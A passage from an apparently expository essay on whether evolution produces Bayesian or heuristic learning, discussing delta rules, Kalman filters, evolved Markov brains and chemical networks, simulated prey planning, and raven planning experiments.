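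The delta rule does slightly worse at the tenth flower because it gives recent flowers more weight than early ones, although all ten are equally informative. Its best learning rate in this example is about 0.135. The table gives each rule's typical (root-mean-square) error at its best rate. A bee that never learned would have a typical error of 0.289.

| Rule | β = 0.135 | β = 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
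| Delta rule | 0.126 | 0.144 |
| Tally | 0.201 | 0.118 |

The delta rule therefore achieves about 95% of the possible improvement over not learning. The remaining 5% may be hard for a search to find. Written as trees, the two formulas differ at one tip, where the delta rule has V_old and the tally has 0.5. But changing only this tip makes the bee perform much worse, and so does only lowering β to 1/12. A lineage needs both changes to benefit fully, and β has to fall much of the way before the tip changes or at the same time.

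Méndez Salinas replaced the trees with small neural networks that take the reward and the old estimate as inputs and produce the new estimate. Mutations change the connection strengths. His simplest network evolved to behave exactly like the delta rule. When he added a constant input, the same network first behaved like the delta rule and then evolved into the tally. He notes that this order agrees with Trimmer and colleagues' results.

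A network that only adds up weighted inputs can compute the delta rule, β·λ + (1 − β)·V_old, but not the tally, β·λ + V_old − β/2, which also needs a constant. Méndez Salinas's simplest network could not express the tally, so it ended at the delta rule. Larger networks evolved more slowly and did no better. In a more demanding task, only some networks, which were even more complex, outperformed the delta rule.

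None of the networks in the flower task had an input for the number of flowers visited so far, which a Bayesian would need. These experiments therefore show that selection finds a good rule among those that carry one number forward, but they do not compare such rules with an explicit Bayesian.

### The rules that a search can express

The same limit applies to an early experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. *The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990) started with networks that could not learn and evolved the formula by which they changed their connections. The formula could use a connection's current strength, the activity of the input and output units it joined, and the correct output. A string of 35 bits set the coefficients of these four quantities and their six pairwise products, which allows about 34 billion strings. Each formula's fitness was how well randomly initialised networks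 using it learned a set of tasks, typically 20.

Several successful formulas evolved, including the delta rule. In this setting, the delta rule changes a connection's strength by a constant times the input's activity times the output error, so it needs only two of the ten terms. Chalmers acknowledges that he knew the delta rule would work in these networks and chose an encoding that included it. The encoding had no variable for how uncertain a connection's strength was.

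Searches with more realistic neurons have also focused on learning from errors. *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* evolves formulas for neurons that communicate by brief pulses. In one task, a neuron receives a signal of how far its output is from the target. The known solution used as a reference is again a delta rule, which changes each connection in proportion to the error times the connection's recent input.

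Other searches have evolved learning rules more specialised than a single fixed average. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues evolved near-optimal learning rules for simulated bumblebees, and the bees avoided risk. A fast learner can avoid risk without disliking it. After one empty flower of a colour whose reward varies, its estimate for that colour drops sharply, and if it then stays away, it never finds out that the colour is good on average. Someone who fitted a utility function to its choices would attribute this risk avoidance to its values rather than its learning rate.

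Kruschke and Hullinger (2010), in *Evolution of attention in learning*, selected simulated learners for accuracy over a whole lifetime, which favors fast learning. The learners evolved selective attention, learning more about some cues than others. This saves time but means ignoring some information. Learning speed also seems to matter outside simulations. Kruschke and Hullinger cite a study by Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka in which bee colonies that learned faster collected significantly more food.

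Selection can also speed up learning by changing what an animal starts with. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, study how selection across generations gives neural networks a structure that affects their later learning. The journal *eLife* judged the study useful but its evidence incomplete. If the effect is real, a better inherited starting point could substitute for a better learning rule, much as a good prior lets a Bayesian learn from less data.

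### When learning evolves at all

An animal that inherits the right behaviour doesn't need to learn it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* finds that evolution favours reflexes when patterns stay the same across generations, and learning when patterns differ between generations but hold for part of a lifetime. In these simulations, reflexes had to evolve first because learning was built out of them.

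Kozielska and Weissing (2024), in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, measured where the boundary lies in one model. The simulated animals judge food by a cue, such as colour, that takes values around a circle. Food quality peaks at one point on the circle and falls with distance from it. Each animal has a ten-node neural network that predicts an item's quality from its cue. It can spend the start of its life sampling items and adjusting four of the network's connections by the delta rule. After that it only forages, repeatedly choosing the item with the highest predicted quality from a set of five. The delta rule is built in, so selection acts on the network, the learning rate and the number of samples.

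An animal that chose at random would get about 41% of the energy in the best item on offer. Populations that could not learn did no better than that when the richest cue moved a long way in every generation. When the cue moved a short way once every hundred generations, these populations chose practically as well as learners and gained more energy, because they spent no time sampling. Selection had adjusted their inherited networks quickly enough to follow the change. The replicator equation describes this kind of learning by a population, which removes the benefit of learning by individuals when it is fast enough.

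When the cue moved every generation, animals that lived for 500 time steps evolved to learn for around 17 of them. Where learning evolved, its duration hardly depended on how often or how far the cue moved. Kozielska and Weissing explain this by saying that once learning was effective, the inherited predictions stayed roughly constant instead of following the environment, and each animal corrected them for itself.

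Lifespan had a clearer effect. When animals lived for only 50 time steps, each sample took up 2% of an animal's life. Learning evolved in fewer environments, and the animals that did learn took fewer samples, although these took up a larger share of their lives. They also made worse choices afterwards. The agent budget here includes the time an animal has left to use what it learns.

The evolutionary search also limited the results. In a population with random networks, learning has no benefit at first, so selection can eliminate it before a useful network appears. Kozielska and Weissing avoided this by fixing the learning period at 20 samples for the first 10,000 generations. Some populations still lost learning when keeping it could have raised their fitness, and some of these later regained it.

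Learning also evolved less readily when good food was restricted to a narrow range of cues. Information was valuable in that case because mistakes were more harmful, but it took a long time to get, since most random samples came from worthless food and indicated little about where the good food was.

### When a delta rule is exactly Bayesian

The delta rule's heavier weighting of recent evidence is a defect in the flower task, where the fill rate never changes, but it can be optimal when the quantity being estimated drifts.

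Suppose a quantity x, such as the amount of nectar in a patch, changes between visits by a random Gaussian amount with mean zero and variance q. On each visit, the animal gets a reading y, which is x plus Gaussian noise with variance r. Before the reading, its belief about x is a Gaussian with mean V and variance M. Bayes' rule multiplies this belief by the likelihood of the reading:

exp(−(x − V)²/(2M)) · exp(−(y − x)²/(2r)).

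The product is proportional to another Gaussian, with mean and variance

V + K·(y − V) and K·r, where K = M/(M + r).

The update to the mean is a delta rule with learning rate K. The drift then adds q to the variance, so M is K·r + q before the next reading. Engineers call this procedure the *Kalman filter*.

The readings do not affect K, which depends only on q, r and the initial uncertainty. It settles when M stops changing:

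M = M·r/(M + r) + q, so M² − q·M − q·r = 0 and M = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

With a drift variance of 1 and a noise variance of 6, M = (1 + √25)/2 = 3, and the learning rate is 3/(3 + 6) = 1/3. If the animal is very unsure at first, with M = 30, the learning rates for its first five readings are 0.83, 0.50, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.35. After that, a Bayesian's estimates are nearly the same as those of a delta rule with a fixed rate of 1/3.

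An animal that inherits the rate 1/3 does not need to know q or r, or to store its uncertainty, which returns to a variance of 2 after every reading. Selection only has to find one number, and an approximate value is enough. A rate of 0.25 raises the mean squared error from 2 to about 2.14, and a rate of 0.5 to about 2.33.

The equivalence is harder to maintain when an animal learns about several signals at once. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) compares the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the Kalman filter. Both predict a reward by adding up the values of the signals present. The Rescorla-Wagner rule stores one value per signal, while the Kalman filter also stores how uncertain each value is and how the uncertainties are related. With ten signals, the Kalman filter needs 65 numbers instead of 10.

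The extra numbers let the Kalman filter reproduce *backward blocking*, an effect seen in animals. When food follows a light and a tone presented together, and later follows the light alone, animals often begin to respond less to the tone. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot produce this effect, because it changes only the values of signals that are present. The Kalman filter also stores how the two values are related. They add up to one meal, so when the filter raises the light's value, it lowers the tone's.

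A second difference concerns animals that meet a signal repeatedly without reward and then learn more slowly once rewards begin. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts no slowing, because an animal that correctly expects no reward makes no error. In the Kalman filter, each unrewarded presentation reduces the uncertainty about the signal, which lowers the learning rate.

These effects are evidence against the simplest delta rule, but they are weaker evidence for explicit probabilities, because a modified Rescorla-Wagner rule that also adjusts the values of absent signals can produce backward blocking. Gershman treats the filter as a way to explain many such effects together, and he cites separate evidence that people and other animals can report their uncertainty fairly accurately.

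### Sudden changes

The Kalman filter's learning rate settles because the drift is always equally strong. Many quantities instead stay constant for a while and then jump, as when a flower patch finishes blooming. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) gives the example of a share price that varies around $10 with a variance of 1 and then suddenly varies around $20.

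No fixed learning rate works well both when the price is stable and just after it changes. With a rate of 0.2, the average estimate is still more than $5 too low after three days at the new price. With a rate of 0.8, the average estimate is within 10 cents of the new price by then, but the variance of the estimate when the price is stable is six times as large.

A Bayesian handles this by considering every time the last jump could have happened. For each possible time, it averages the prices since then, and it weights that average by the probability that the last jump happened at that time. After a surprising price, averages that include only recent prices get more weight. The list of possibilities gets longer with every observation, so Wilson and colleagues replace it with a few delta rules. Each has its own fixed learning rate, and the combined prediction weights each rule by how well it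 has been predicting and how often jumps occur.

With 18 delta rules, the mean squared error when tracking a probability was 0.041, compared with 0.037 for the full Bayesian model. On the two other problems tested, the error was 18% and 44% higher than the Bayesian model's. Wilson, Nassar and colleagues' *Correction* (2018) reports that fixing a coding error that affected these results only slightly changes the comparisons with the Bayesian model, but invalidates the original analysis of how many rules are needed. New calculations for Gaussian data gave a similar result, with a second delta rule improving performance substantially and a third adding little.

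The corrected analysis also changed which model best fits data from thirty people who had predicted the next number in a sequence whose average sometimes jumped. The best model is now a mixture of two delta rules, with average fitted learning rates of 0.92 and 0.43. It fits better than a mixture of three delta rules or the full Bayesian model.

The model uses both delta rules and Bayesian inference, so this result does not show that delta rules are better. The weights on the two rules are approximate probabilities that the last jump was recent or long ago, and the model updates them by Bayes' rule. An animal that worked this way would use explicit Bayesian inference to judge how likely each of these two possibilities is, and a delta rule for everything else.

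An animal can also adjust its learning rate without computing probabilities. Leimar, Quiñones and Bshary (2023), in *Flexible learning in complex worlds*, simulated cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, and meet more client species as they grow up. In one version, the learning rate rises when successive corrections to an estimate go in the same direction, and falls when they alternate. After moving to a more complex environment, these learners did better than learners with constant rates. But both kinds lost only a small proportion of the available rewards, so even this simple addition can bring little benefit in such a setting.

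### Reading a posterior from evolved chemicals

Looking inside an evolved learner should help to settle whether it holds probabilities. McGregor, Vasas and colleagues did this with simulated chemical networks in *Evolution of Associative Learning in Chemical Networks* (2012). Their networks receive pulses of two chemicals, S and C. In some environments, S reliably comes shortly before C, and only in these should the network respond to S by making an output chemical. For example, C could be a toxin and the output an antitoxin that is worth making in advance only if S is a reliable warning.

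In one of the harder tasks, S and C come in pairs in both environments, which differ only in which usually comes first. Some pairs come in the wrong order, so the network has to combine evidence from several pairs. In the best evolved network, a long-lasting memory chemical reacts with S to make the output and a short-lived by-product. If C arrives soon afterwards, it turns the by-product back into the memory chemical. If C comes first, there is no by-product to convert, so the memory is not renewed. Across all the tasks, networks typically had 12 reactions, but five were usually enough for nearly the same fitness.

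McGregor and colleagues then calculated the posterior probability that an ideal observer would give to each environment, and used logistic regression to test how well the chemicals' concentrations predicted it. Logistic regression converts a weighted sum z of the concentrations into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the best evolved networks, the correlation between this probability and the true posterior was 0.97 to 0.98, although selection had rewarded only the right output.

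This is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose 80% of pairs come in the usual order. Each pair with S first multiplies the odds that S is a warning by four, and each pair with C first divides them by four. If the environments are equally likely at first and d is the number of S-first pairs minus the number of C-first pairs, the posterior is

1/(1 + 4^(−d)).

The regression applies a curve of the same form, so it can recover the posterior from any system that keeps a tally of the pairs. The observer's formula, not the network, converts the tally into a probability.

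In an easier task, where C was more common in one environment than in the other, the posterior could be read from random networks with an average correlation of 0.82, even though they performed the task poorly. This is because any chemical that builds up when C arrives will reflect how common C is. In the task that depended on order, the correlation for random networks was only 0.06, so the evolved network's high correlation is good evidence that selection had built something that collects the relevant information.

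McGregor and colleagues tested whether the network uses that information by changing the memory chemicals directly. Making them decay faster weakened the response in the environment where S was a warning, and adding more of them was enough to produce output in the other environment. The memory therefore controls what the network does. These experiments don't show that the decoded probability does too, because it is a weighted sum that also includes the output and a waste product, and no reaction in the network computes it.

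The memory could still count as a compressed posterior, like the bee's estimate and counter. A further test would be to make antitoxin production use more resources. An explicit Bayesian with the same evidence would then require a higher probability before making it. In the chemical network, fixed reaction rates determine how much output a given amount of memory produces, so adjusting the response would take further selection. McGregor and colleagues also expect such a network to need a separate set of reactions for every new association, whereas a brain can use the same learning mechanism at each of its synapses.

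## Digital brains evolved to tell a signal from noise

McGregor and colleagues' chemical networks had to combine evidence from several pairs of pulses because any single pair could be misleading. In *Computational evolution of decision-making strategies*, Kvam, Cesario and colleagues (2015) evolved simulated brains in easy worlds, where one observation is nearly conclusive, and in hard worlds, where single observations are more misleading and an agent needs many. If selection produces mechanisms for weighing evidence only where they are useful, brains from the two kinds of world should differ.

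### Brains made of logic gates

The agents had *Markov brains*, which Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017) describe in *Markov Brains*. A Markov brain is a set of nodes joined by logic gates. In Kvam and colleagues' version, each node holds a 0 or a 1. A gate reads some of the nodes, looks up their combination in a table and writes the result to other nodes. An AND gate, for example, writes a 1 only if both nodes it reads hold a 1. All the gates act at once, and a node returns to 0 unless a gate sets it to 1. A brain can therefore remember a value only if a loop of gates keeps rewriting it.

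A long string of numbers encodes the gates. Each gene specifies which nodes a gate reads, which it writes to, and its table's contents. Mutations can rewire a gate, change its table, or add and remove gates. The encoding has no built-in counting or probabilities, so evolution has to build either one out of gates. The searches for learning rules in the previous section mostly varied a single formula or a small network.

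Each digital brain in Kvam and colleagues' study had 16 nodes. Two received the input, two gave the answer, and the other twelve were available for memory and processing.

In each trial, the agent had to identify whether its input came from a source called "signal" or one called "noise". The source sent two binary digits per time step. At 90% reliability, the signal source sent a 0 on the left 90% of the time and, independently, a 1 on the right 90% of the time. It therefore sent 01 in 81% of steps, 00 and 11 in 9% each, and 10 in 1%. The noise source swapped the frequencies of 01 and 10. The agent answered by showing 01 or 10 on its output nodes, and the trial ended after 100 inputs if it had not answered. It earned one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. An agent's chance of producing each member of the next generation was proportional to its score over 100 trials.

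The experiment combined seven levels of reliability, from 60% to 90%, with nine waiting times, from 10 to 50 steps, during which agents could not answer. For each of the 63 combinations, Kvam and colleagues evolved 100 populations of 100 agents for 10,000 generations.

In every trial, reliability also started at 50%, which is chance, and rose by one percentage point per step to its final level. The gradual increase was meant partly to imitate an object coming into view and partly to keep agents from just copying their first input.

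### How much one input is worth

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is a Bayesian way to decide between two hypotheses as evidence arrives. Suppose the two sources are equally likely at first and inputs have a constant reliability r. By Bayes' rule, each input multiplies the odds in favour of "signal" by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that input under "signal" divided by its probability under "noise". For the input 01 this is

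r² / (1 − r)².

The input 10 divides the odds by the same factor, and 00 and 11 leave them unchanged because both sources send them equally often. If d is the number of 01 inputs minus the number of 10 inputs, the odds are (r²/(1−r)²)^d. The test continues until the odds are far enough from even to choose an answer. For a fixed reliability, this happens when either 01 or 10 has appeared enough more times than the other.

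At 90% reliability, the likelihood ratio is 0.81/0.01 = 81, so one informative input gives a confidence of 81/82, or about 99%. At 60%, the ratio is 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, so one informative input gives 69% confidence. A lead of two gives 84%, three gives 92%, and four gives 96%.

| Reliability | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after one informative input | Lead needed for 95% | Average number of inputs to reach it |
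|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 69% | 4 | 18.5 |
| 70% | 5.4 | 84% | 2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 16 | 94% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 81 | 99% | 1 | 1.2 |

A heuristic that copies the first informative input to the output is therefore nearly Bayesian in the easiest world, but wrong almost a third of the time in the hardest. A single gate can implement it without detecting uninformative inputs, because 00 and 11 on the output nodes don't count as answers.

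A rule that waits for a lead of four has to distinguish seven values of d, from −3 to 3, which takes three nodes. The next value of d depends on five nodes, these three and the two inputs. Hintze and colleagues typically let a gate read at most four nodes, so keeping the count would take several gates. Sixteen nodes are more than enough for this counter, but the search has to find the right wiring.

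The calculation ignores the gradual rise in signal strength. In the easiest world, an input at the tenth step is only slightly more informative than one in the hardest world, because reliability takes 40 steps to reach 90%. The figures apply best to waiting times of 40 or 50 steps, because the signal then reaches full strength before the agent can answer.

### What evolved

Brains started with about 25 to 30 connections between nodes, and in every condition they lost some during the first few hundred generations. After that, the numbers of connections diverged. With a waiting time of 40 steps, brains in the easiest worlds shrank to about 15 to 20 connections, while those in worlds of medium difficulty ended with about 25 to 30. In the hardest worlds, brains approached 35 connections and were still growing when the experiment stopped.

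Most populations reached almost perfect accuracy. The exceptions were in hard worlds with short waiting times. Kvam and colleagues report 82% accuracy in one such condition.

The agents that failed could have gathered enough evidence, because any agent could stay silent after its waiting time ended and collect more inputs. In the hardest world, an agent that counted inputs for nearly all 100 steps would be right more than 99% of the time, whatever the waiting time. Answering early earned no extra points. The forced wait seems to have helped the search by preventing premature answers. Without it, a brain that answers early scores well above zero, and improving on that requires evolving both a memory and a way to hold back the answer.

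The 82% is also close to the 84% that an agent would achieve by answering at a lead of two. One would expect this if the populations had found some way to combine evidence and then stopped improving. But it may be a coincidence, since the 82% is an average over many populations, which could have used different strategies.

Kvam and colleagues also correlated each agent's final answer with its earlier inputs. In hard worlds, answers correlated with a longer stretch of inputs, and the correlations were more even across that stretch. In easy worlds, answers correlated mostly with the latest inputs. The researchers interpret this as a range of strategies, from something like sequential sampling in hard worlds to one closer to a one-input heuristic in easy worlds.

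These correlations are weaker evidence than the difference in brain size, because an agent's answers can correlate with an input it ignored. The source determines the frequencies of all the inputs, and an accurate agent's answer matches the source. If an agent is always right, its answers have a correlation of 0.88 with any input that is 90% reliable and 0.28 with any input that is 60% reliable, whether or not it used that input. The gradual rise in reliability therefore creates some of the reported pattern. In the easiest world, reliability rises for 40 steps, so later inputs correlate more strongly with the right answer. In the hardest world, it rises for only ten steps, and all inputs after that are equally informative.

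A Bayesian that knew about the rise in reliability would also give late inputs more weight in the easy world. The log of the likelihood ratio is 4.39 at 90% reliability and 0.81 at 60%, so one late input should outweigh five early ones. Heavy reliance on recent inputs can therefore result from good inference or from a short memory. Changing one past input while holding the others fixed would better test whether the agent uses that input.

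In this experiment, simple brains evolved where the decision was easy. That still counts against the view, proposed by some psychologists, that people fall back on simple rules when options are hard to tell apart. Kvam and colleagues see more support for *ecological rationality*, the idea that different environments favour different strategies. The theory that evolution equips animals with an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics is based on the same idea.

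### Small brains without a penalty for size

Energy use can't explain why the digital brains were smaller in easy worlds, although one would expect it to have that effect in real animals. Fitness depended only on correct answers, and extra connections carried no penalty. Each agent had a fixed number of nodes available, the same in every world.

Kvam and colleagues suspect that mutation is responsible. A decision that passes through more gates has more places where a mutation can disrupt it, so a large brain tends to produce more defective offspring. Its lineage outgrows a simpler brain's only if its extra accuracy makes up for those offspring. As a second explanation, they suggest that mutations that remove connections do little harm in easy worlds, where brains need fewer connections.

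A rough calculation shows why the first explanation is plausible. In the easiest world, after a long wait, the copying rule is right 98.8% of the time, so another rule can gain at most 1.2 percentage points, which is hardly enough for selection to outweigh chance in a population of 100. Kvam and colleagues give a point mutation rate of 0.005% per site and a typical gene length of about 300 sites, so about 1.5% of offspring inherit a new mutation in any given gene. Many of these mutations are harmless, but the total risk is of the same order as the largest possible benefit. In the hardest world, the possible gain over copying is about 30 points, which can outweigh the mutation risk of many extra genes.

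The true mutation rate may have been higher. Kvam and colleagues describe their rates as consistent with earlier experiments, including those in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012), which used a rate of 0.5% per site. At that rate, a gene of 300 sites would have a new mutation in more than three quarters of offspring.

How easily evolution can find a strategy also matters. The copying rule needs only one gate, so a population can find it almost by accident. A counter is useful only when several gates fit together, and the 82% condition suggests that many populations had trouble assembling one. But brains of 15 to 20 connections are much larger than the copying rule requires, since a gate with two inputs and two outputs adds at most four. Either the agents in easy worlds were doing something more elaborate, or many of their connections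 had no effect and neither mutation nor selection had removed them.

### Tallies and probabilities

Kvam and colleagues describe sequential sampling as a form of Bayesian inference, which is right for behaviour in a single world. At 60% reliability, each value of the tally d corresponds to exactly one posterior probability, as in the chemical networks, so an agent that answers at a lead of four answers at 96% confidence. Recordings from primate brains suggest that these brains also accumulate evidence up to a threshold.

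But the probability that corresponds to a given tally depends on the reliability. A lead of two means odds of about 5 to 1 at 60% reliability and 6,561 to 1 at 90%. Each population evolved with only one final reliability, so selection could build the right threshold into the wiring without any part of the brain representing a probability.

Moving an agent from the hardest world to the easiest would help to distinguish a fixed threshold from explicit Bayesian reasoning. With a fixed threshold, the agent would still wait for a lead of four. An explicit Bayesian that was unsure of the reliability could infer it from how often 00 and 11 appear, and would then answer sooner. Those inputs give no evidence about the source, but they make up 48% of inputs at 60% reliability and only 18% at 90%. Kvam and colleagues did not evolve agents in worlds of mixed difficulty, but they consider it plausible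 that such agents would converge on a single strategy for all difficulties.

Changing the stakes would be another test, as with the chemical networks, because an explicit Bayesian could adjust without further evolution. In the original task, a wrong answer is no worse than silence, so an agent that reaches the last input should always guess. If a wrong answer lost c points, the agent should guess only when its confidence is above c/(1 + c). With a loss of nine points, it would need more than 90% confidence, which in the hardest world requires a lead of three. *Rewards, risks, and reaching the right strategy* (Kvam and Hintze, 2018) examines stakes and how evolution might get from heuristics to optimal decisions.

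### Measuring what an evolved brain represents

Marstaller and colleagues approached the same kind of brain from the inside. They wanted to measure how much a brain's internal state reveals about the world beyond what its sensors currently show. A camera's memory matches the scene in front of it perfectly, for example, but contains nothing that isn't already in the light reaching its chip. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state. Their measure is

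R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M),

where H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that infotaxis also uses. R is the number of bits by which knowing the internal state reduces an observer's uncertainty about the world, once the observer already knows the sensor readings. For the camera, R is zero. If a bee remembers perfectly whether a patch it can no longer see is full or empty, and the two are equally likely, R is 1 bit. If its memory is right 90% of the time, R is about 0.53 bits.

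The agents moved along the bottom row of a 20 by 20 grid while a block fell diagonally towards them. They had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings could come from a block of either size. To solve the task, an agent had to compare readings from at least two moments and anticipate where the block would land.

After 10,000 generations, 18 of 200 populations of Markov brains had produced an agent that handled all 80 possible starting positions correctly. None of 200 populations of artificial neural networks did, although the best got 77 right. R increased during evolution in both kinds of brain. Among the Markov brains, populations with higher R tended to have higher fitness, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The Markov brains' actions also became less predictable from the latest sensor reading over the generations.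 R was highest when Marstaller and colleagues compared the internal state with the state of the world two steps earlier, which fits the task because detecting the direction of movement takes two readings.

In the neural networks, R did not correlate significantly with fitness. Marstaller and colleagues suggest that these networks had more difficulty forming memories. The measurement may also have missed some of what the networks stored, because their internal values ranged continuously from −1 to 1 but the calculation of R kept only whether each was negative. Discarding this detail can lower R but not raise it, and would remove most of the information in a graded quantity such as a degree of confidence.

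R is therefore good evidence that selection produced internal states carrying information about hidden parts of the world, at least in a task that requires memory. It doesn't show that any of those states represent probabilities. The forgetful bee's memory holds only "full" or "empty", and an observer works out the 90% from many trials. Agents in the falling-block task also had little need to represent degrees of confidence, because a block never changed its size or direction and the sensors never misfired.

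Even a brain this small is hard to understand by reading its mechanism directly. Marstaller and colleagues reduced one perfect brain to eight logical formulas, which describe exactly how each node changes but are hard to follow. Information about a single feature, such as the block's direction, was often spread over several nodes.

In *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems*, Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015) report that agents that fail to solve the block task usually get stuck at about 80% of the maximum fitness. They tried to help evolution by adding information-theoretic measures to the fitness score, which rewarded brains for how they processed information as well as for what they achieved. Ordinary natural selection doesn't reward information processing directly, so an internal representation has to improve behaviour before selection can favour it.

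## When looking ahead pays for animals

Marstaller and colleagues' digital brains had to catch blocks that fell the same way whatever the brains did. A hunted animal has a harder problem, because the predator reacts to its moves. The prey could work out at each step where its possible moves might lead, or repeat an escape route that has worked before. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey using each strategy to find out where planning improves survival.

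### A prey that simulates its predator

The world is a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The prey starts in the middle of one edge and must reach a refuge in the middle of the opposite edge, at least fourteen moves away. The predator starts at a random place. It heads for the prey three quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random. It often moves two cells at once, which makes it 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average.

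The planning prey has a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator moves. When the predator is out of sight, the prey maintains an approximate belief state about its location. Before each move, it repeats three steps:

1. It draws a possible predator location from the belief state.
2. It simulates a chase from there. In situations it has already simulated, it favours moves that turned out well or that it has rarely tried. In new situations, it moves at random until the simulated chase ends.
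3. It credits the outcome to the moves that led to it, with less weight on outcomes further in the future.

After up to 5,000 simulations, the prey makes one real move, usually the one with the best average outcome, and then plans again. This method is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use. With four possible moves per step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, so even with 5,000 simulations the prey can plan only about six steps ahead.

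The habitual prey has a list of routes the best planner took to the refuge. It picks one and follows it to the end, even if the predator is in the way. It becomes more likely to pick routes on which it has survived. Mugan and MacIver copied the routes from the planner so that both kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge, but only the planner could respond to what the predator did.

### Open ground, thickets and patchy cover

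The first experiment had no obstacles, and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Seeing further made no detectable difference to survival with 100 simulations per move, but it helped considerably with 1,000 or 5,000. Better eyesight therefore helped only prey with enough computation to use it.

However, the habitual prey survived about as often as the best planner at every visual range. The planner nearly always escaped by keeping to the edge of the arena, and a prey can store a route like that as a habit. At best, roughly one in ten prey of either kind survived.

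The second experiment added obstacles that blocked movement and sight. The prey could now see any distance unless an obstacle was in the way. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy, which rises from 0 in an empty world to 1 when obstacles fill half the cells. They generated twenty worlds at each of ten levels of clutter.

| Clutter (entropy) | Cells filled | Successful routes | Best planner compared with habit |
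|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–0.3) | Up to 5% | Much alike | No significant difference |
| Medium (0.4–0.6) | 8–15% | Varied | Planner survives more often |
| High (0.7–0.9) | 19–32% | Much alike | No significant difference |

Survival was highest at medium clutter, although even there fewer than half of the planners escaped on average.

On open ground the predator can see the prey wherever it goes, so the prey can do little except run. In dense clutter the prey has few paths to choose from and can't see far enough to choose well. In patchy cover, a single step can hide or expose the prey, and the better step depends on where the predator has just gone. Prey that planned in patchy worlds hid, moved back and forth behind obstacles and drew the predator away from their route. When Mugan and MacIver limited the planner's sight to a few cells in the worlds with the most varied routes, it did no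 better than habitual prey with unlimited sight. It had to plan for every place the predator might be, much as an animal in murky water would.

Planning all the time was also unnecessary. A third kind of prey followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and switched to planning when it entered a well-connected part, where it had more routes to choose from. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned.

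I think the comparison with habit is less favourable to planning than it looks, and the reason is that the habitual prey is blind.

A stored policy can also respond to the predator. A grid of 225 cells allows about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions, and an animal that stored a good move for each could react as flexibly as a planner whenever the predator was in view. Those stored moves would be useless in a different layout, where a planner with a new map could start at once. A heuristic such as "keep an obstacle between you and the predator" might work in many layouts, but Mugan and MacIver didn't test one. Their results therefore show that prey in patchy cover need to respond to the predator, but give weaker evidence that they need to plan.

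### From water to land

Mugan and MacIver connect their results to vertebrates' move onto land, which began around 380 million years ago. They estimate that an eye 10 millimetres across can see a black disk 30 centimetres wide from at most 7 metres away in coastal water, 49 metres in very clear water, 135 metres in air by starlight and 480 metres in air by daylight. A fish often has only about a second to react to what it sees, and a specialised neuron, the Mauthner cell, triggers its fast escape. An animal on land may have a hundred times as long to react.

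Land also has more of the patchy cover in which the planner did best. Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps between obstacles in their worlds with measurements of real habitats. Planning beat habit in worlds that resembled land, most clearly in savanna-like ones, but not significantly in worlds that resembled open coastal water or coral reefs. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), MacIver adds that human ancestors seem to have moved into such landscapes after their split from chimpanzees, and that their brains then grew rapidly.

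This is a plausible account of why planning might have become useful, but the simulation can't show that planning evolved for this reason. The account also doesn't easily explain reptiles. Many have good eyesight and have lived in the same habitats as mammals and birds, yet there is little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may be too demanding for them. Planning time grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the time to look up a stored response stays the same however long the sequence is. Mammals and birds have much larger brains for their size than reptiles, and their warmth makes their neurons work faster.

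None of these drawbacks apply to the simulated prey. The predator waits while the prey runs its 5,000 simulations, and the computation uses no energy. Mugan and MacIver describe their algorithm as biologically infeasible and treat its performance as an upper bound. As with Higginson and colleagues' foragers, we have an estimate of the benefit but not of the resources a real animal would need for the computation.

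Planning may also have begun in calmer circumstances than a chase. Mugan and MacIver suggest that an early mammal entering new territory could have used its sense of smell to plan a route around a predator's den, then repeated the route until it became a habit. In a stable place, planning is useful mainly at the start.

### Ravens that save tools and tokens

Researchers have long disputed whether any living animal plans for a more distant future. Some of the best-known evidence comes from western scrub-jays. According to *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, they store food in places where they would otherwise be unlikely to have any the next morning, whether or not they are full at the time. Critics reply that birds that specialise in hiding food may have inherited tendencies that produce this behaviour without any general ability to plan.

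Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath therefore tested ravens in 2017 on tasks that did not involve hiding food. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes their procedure. The ravens first learned to drop a stone into an apparatus for food and to give a bottle cap to a person for food. They had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the bottle cap. They also spent five minutes with distractors, objects that never earned them anything. In the tests, a raven chose one item from a set and usually had to wait before it could use the item.

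| Test, in the order performed | Items on offer | Wait | Trials with stone / cap | Success by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Useful object, three distractors | 15 minutes | 14 / 36 | 25% |
| Second | The same, plus a small food reward | 15 minutes | 14 / 14 | 20% |
| Third | Useful object, three distractors | 17 hours | 6 / 6 | 25% |
| Fourth | The same, plus a small food reward | None | 14 / 14 | 20% |

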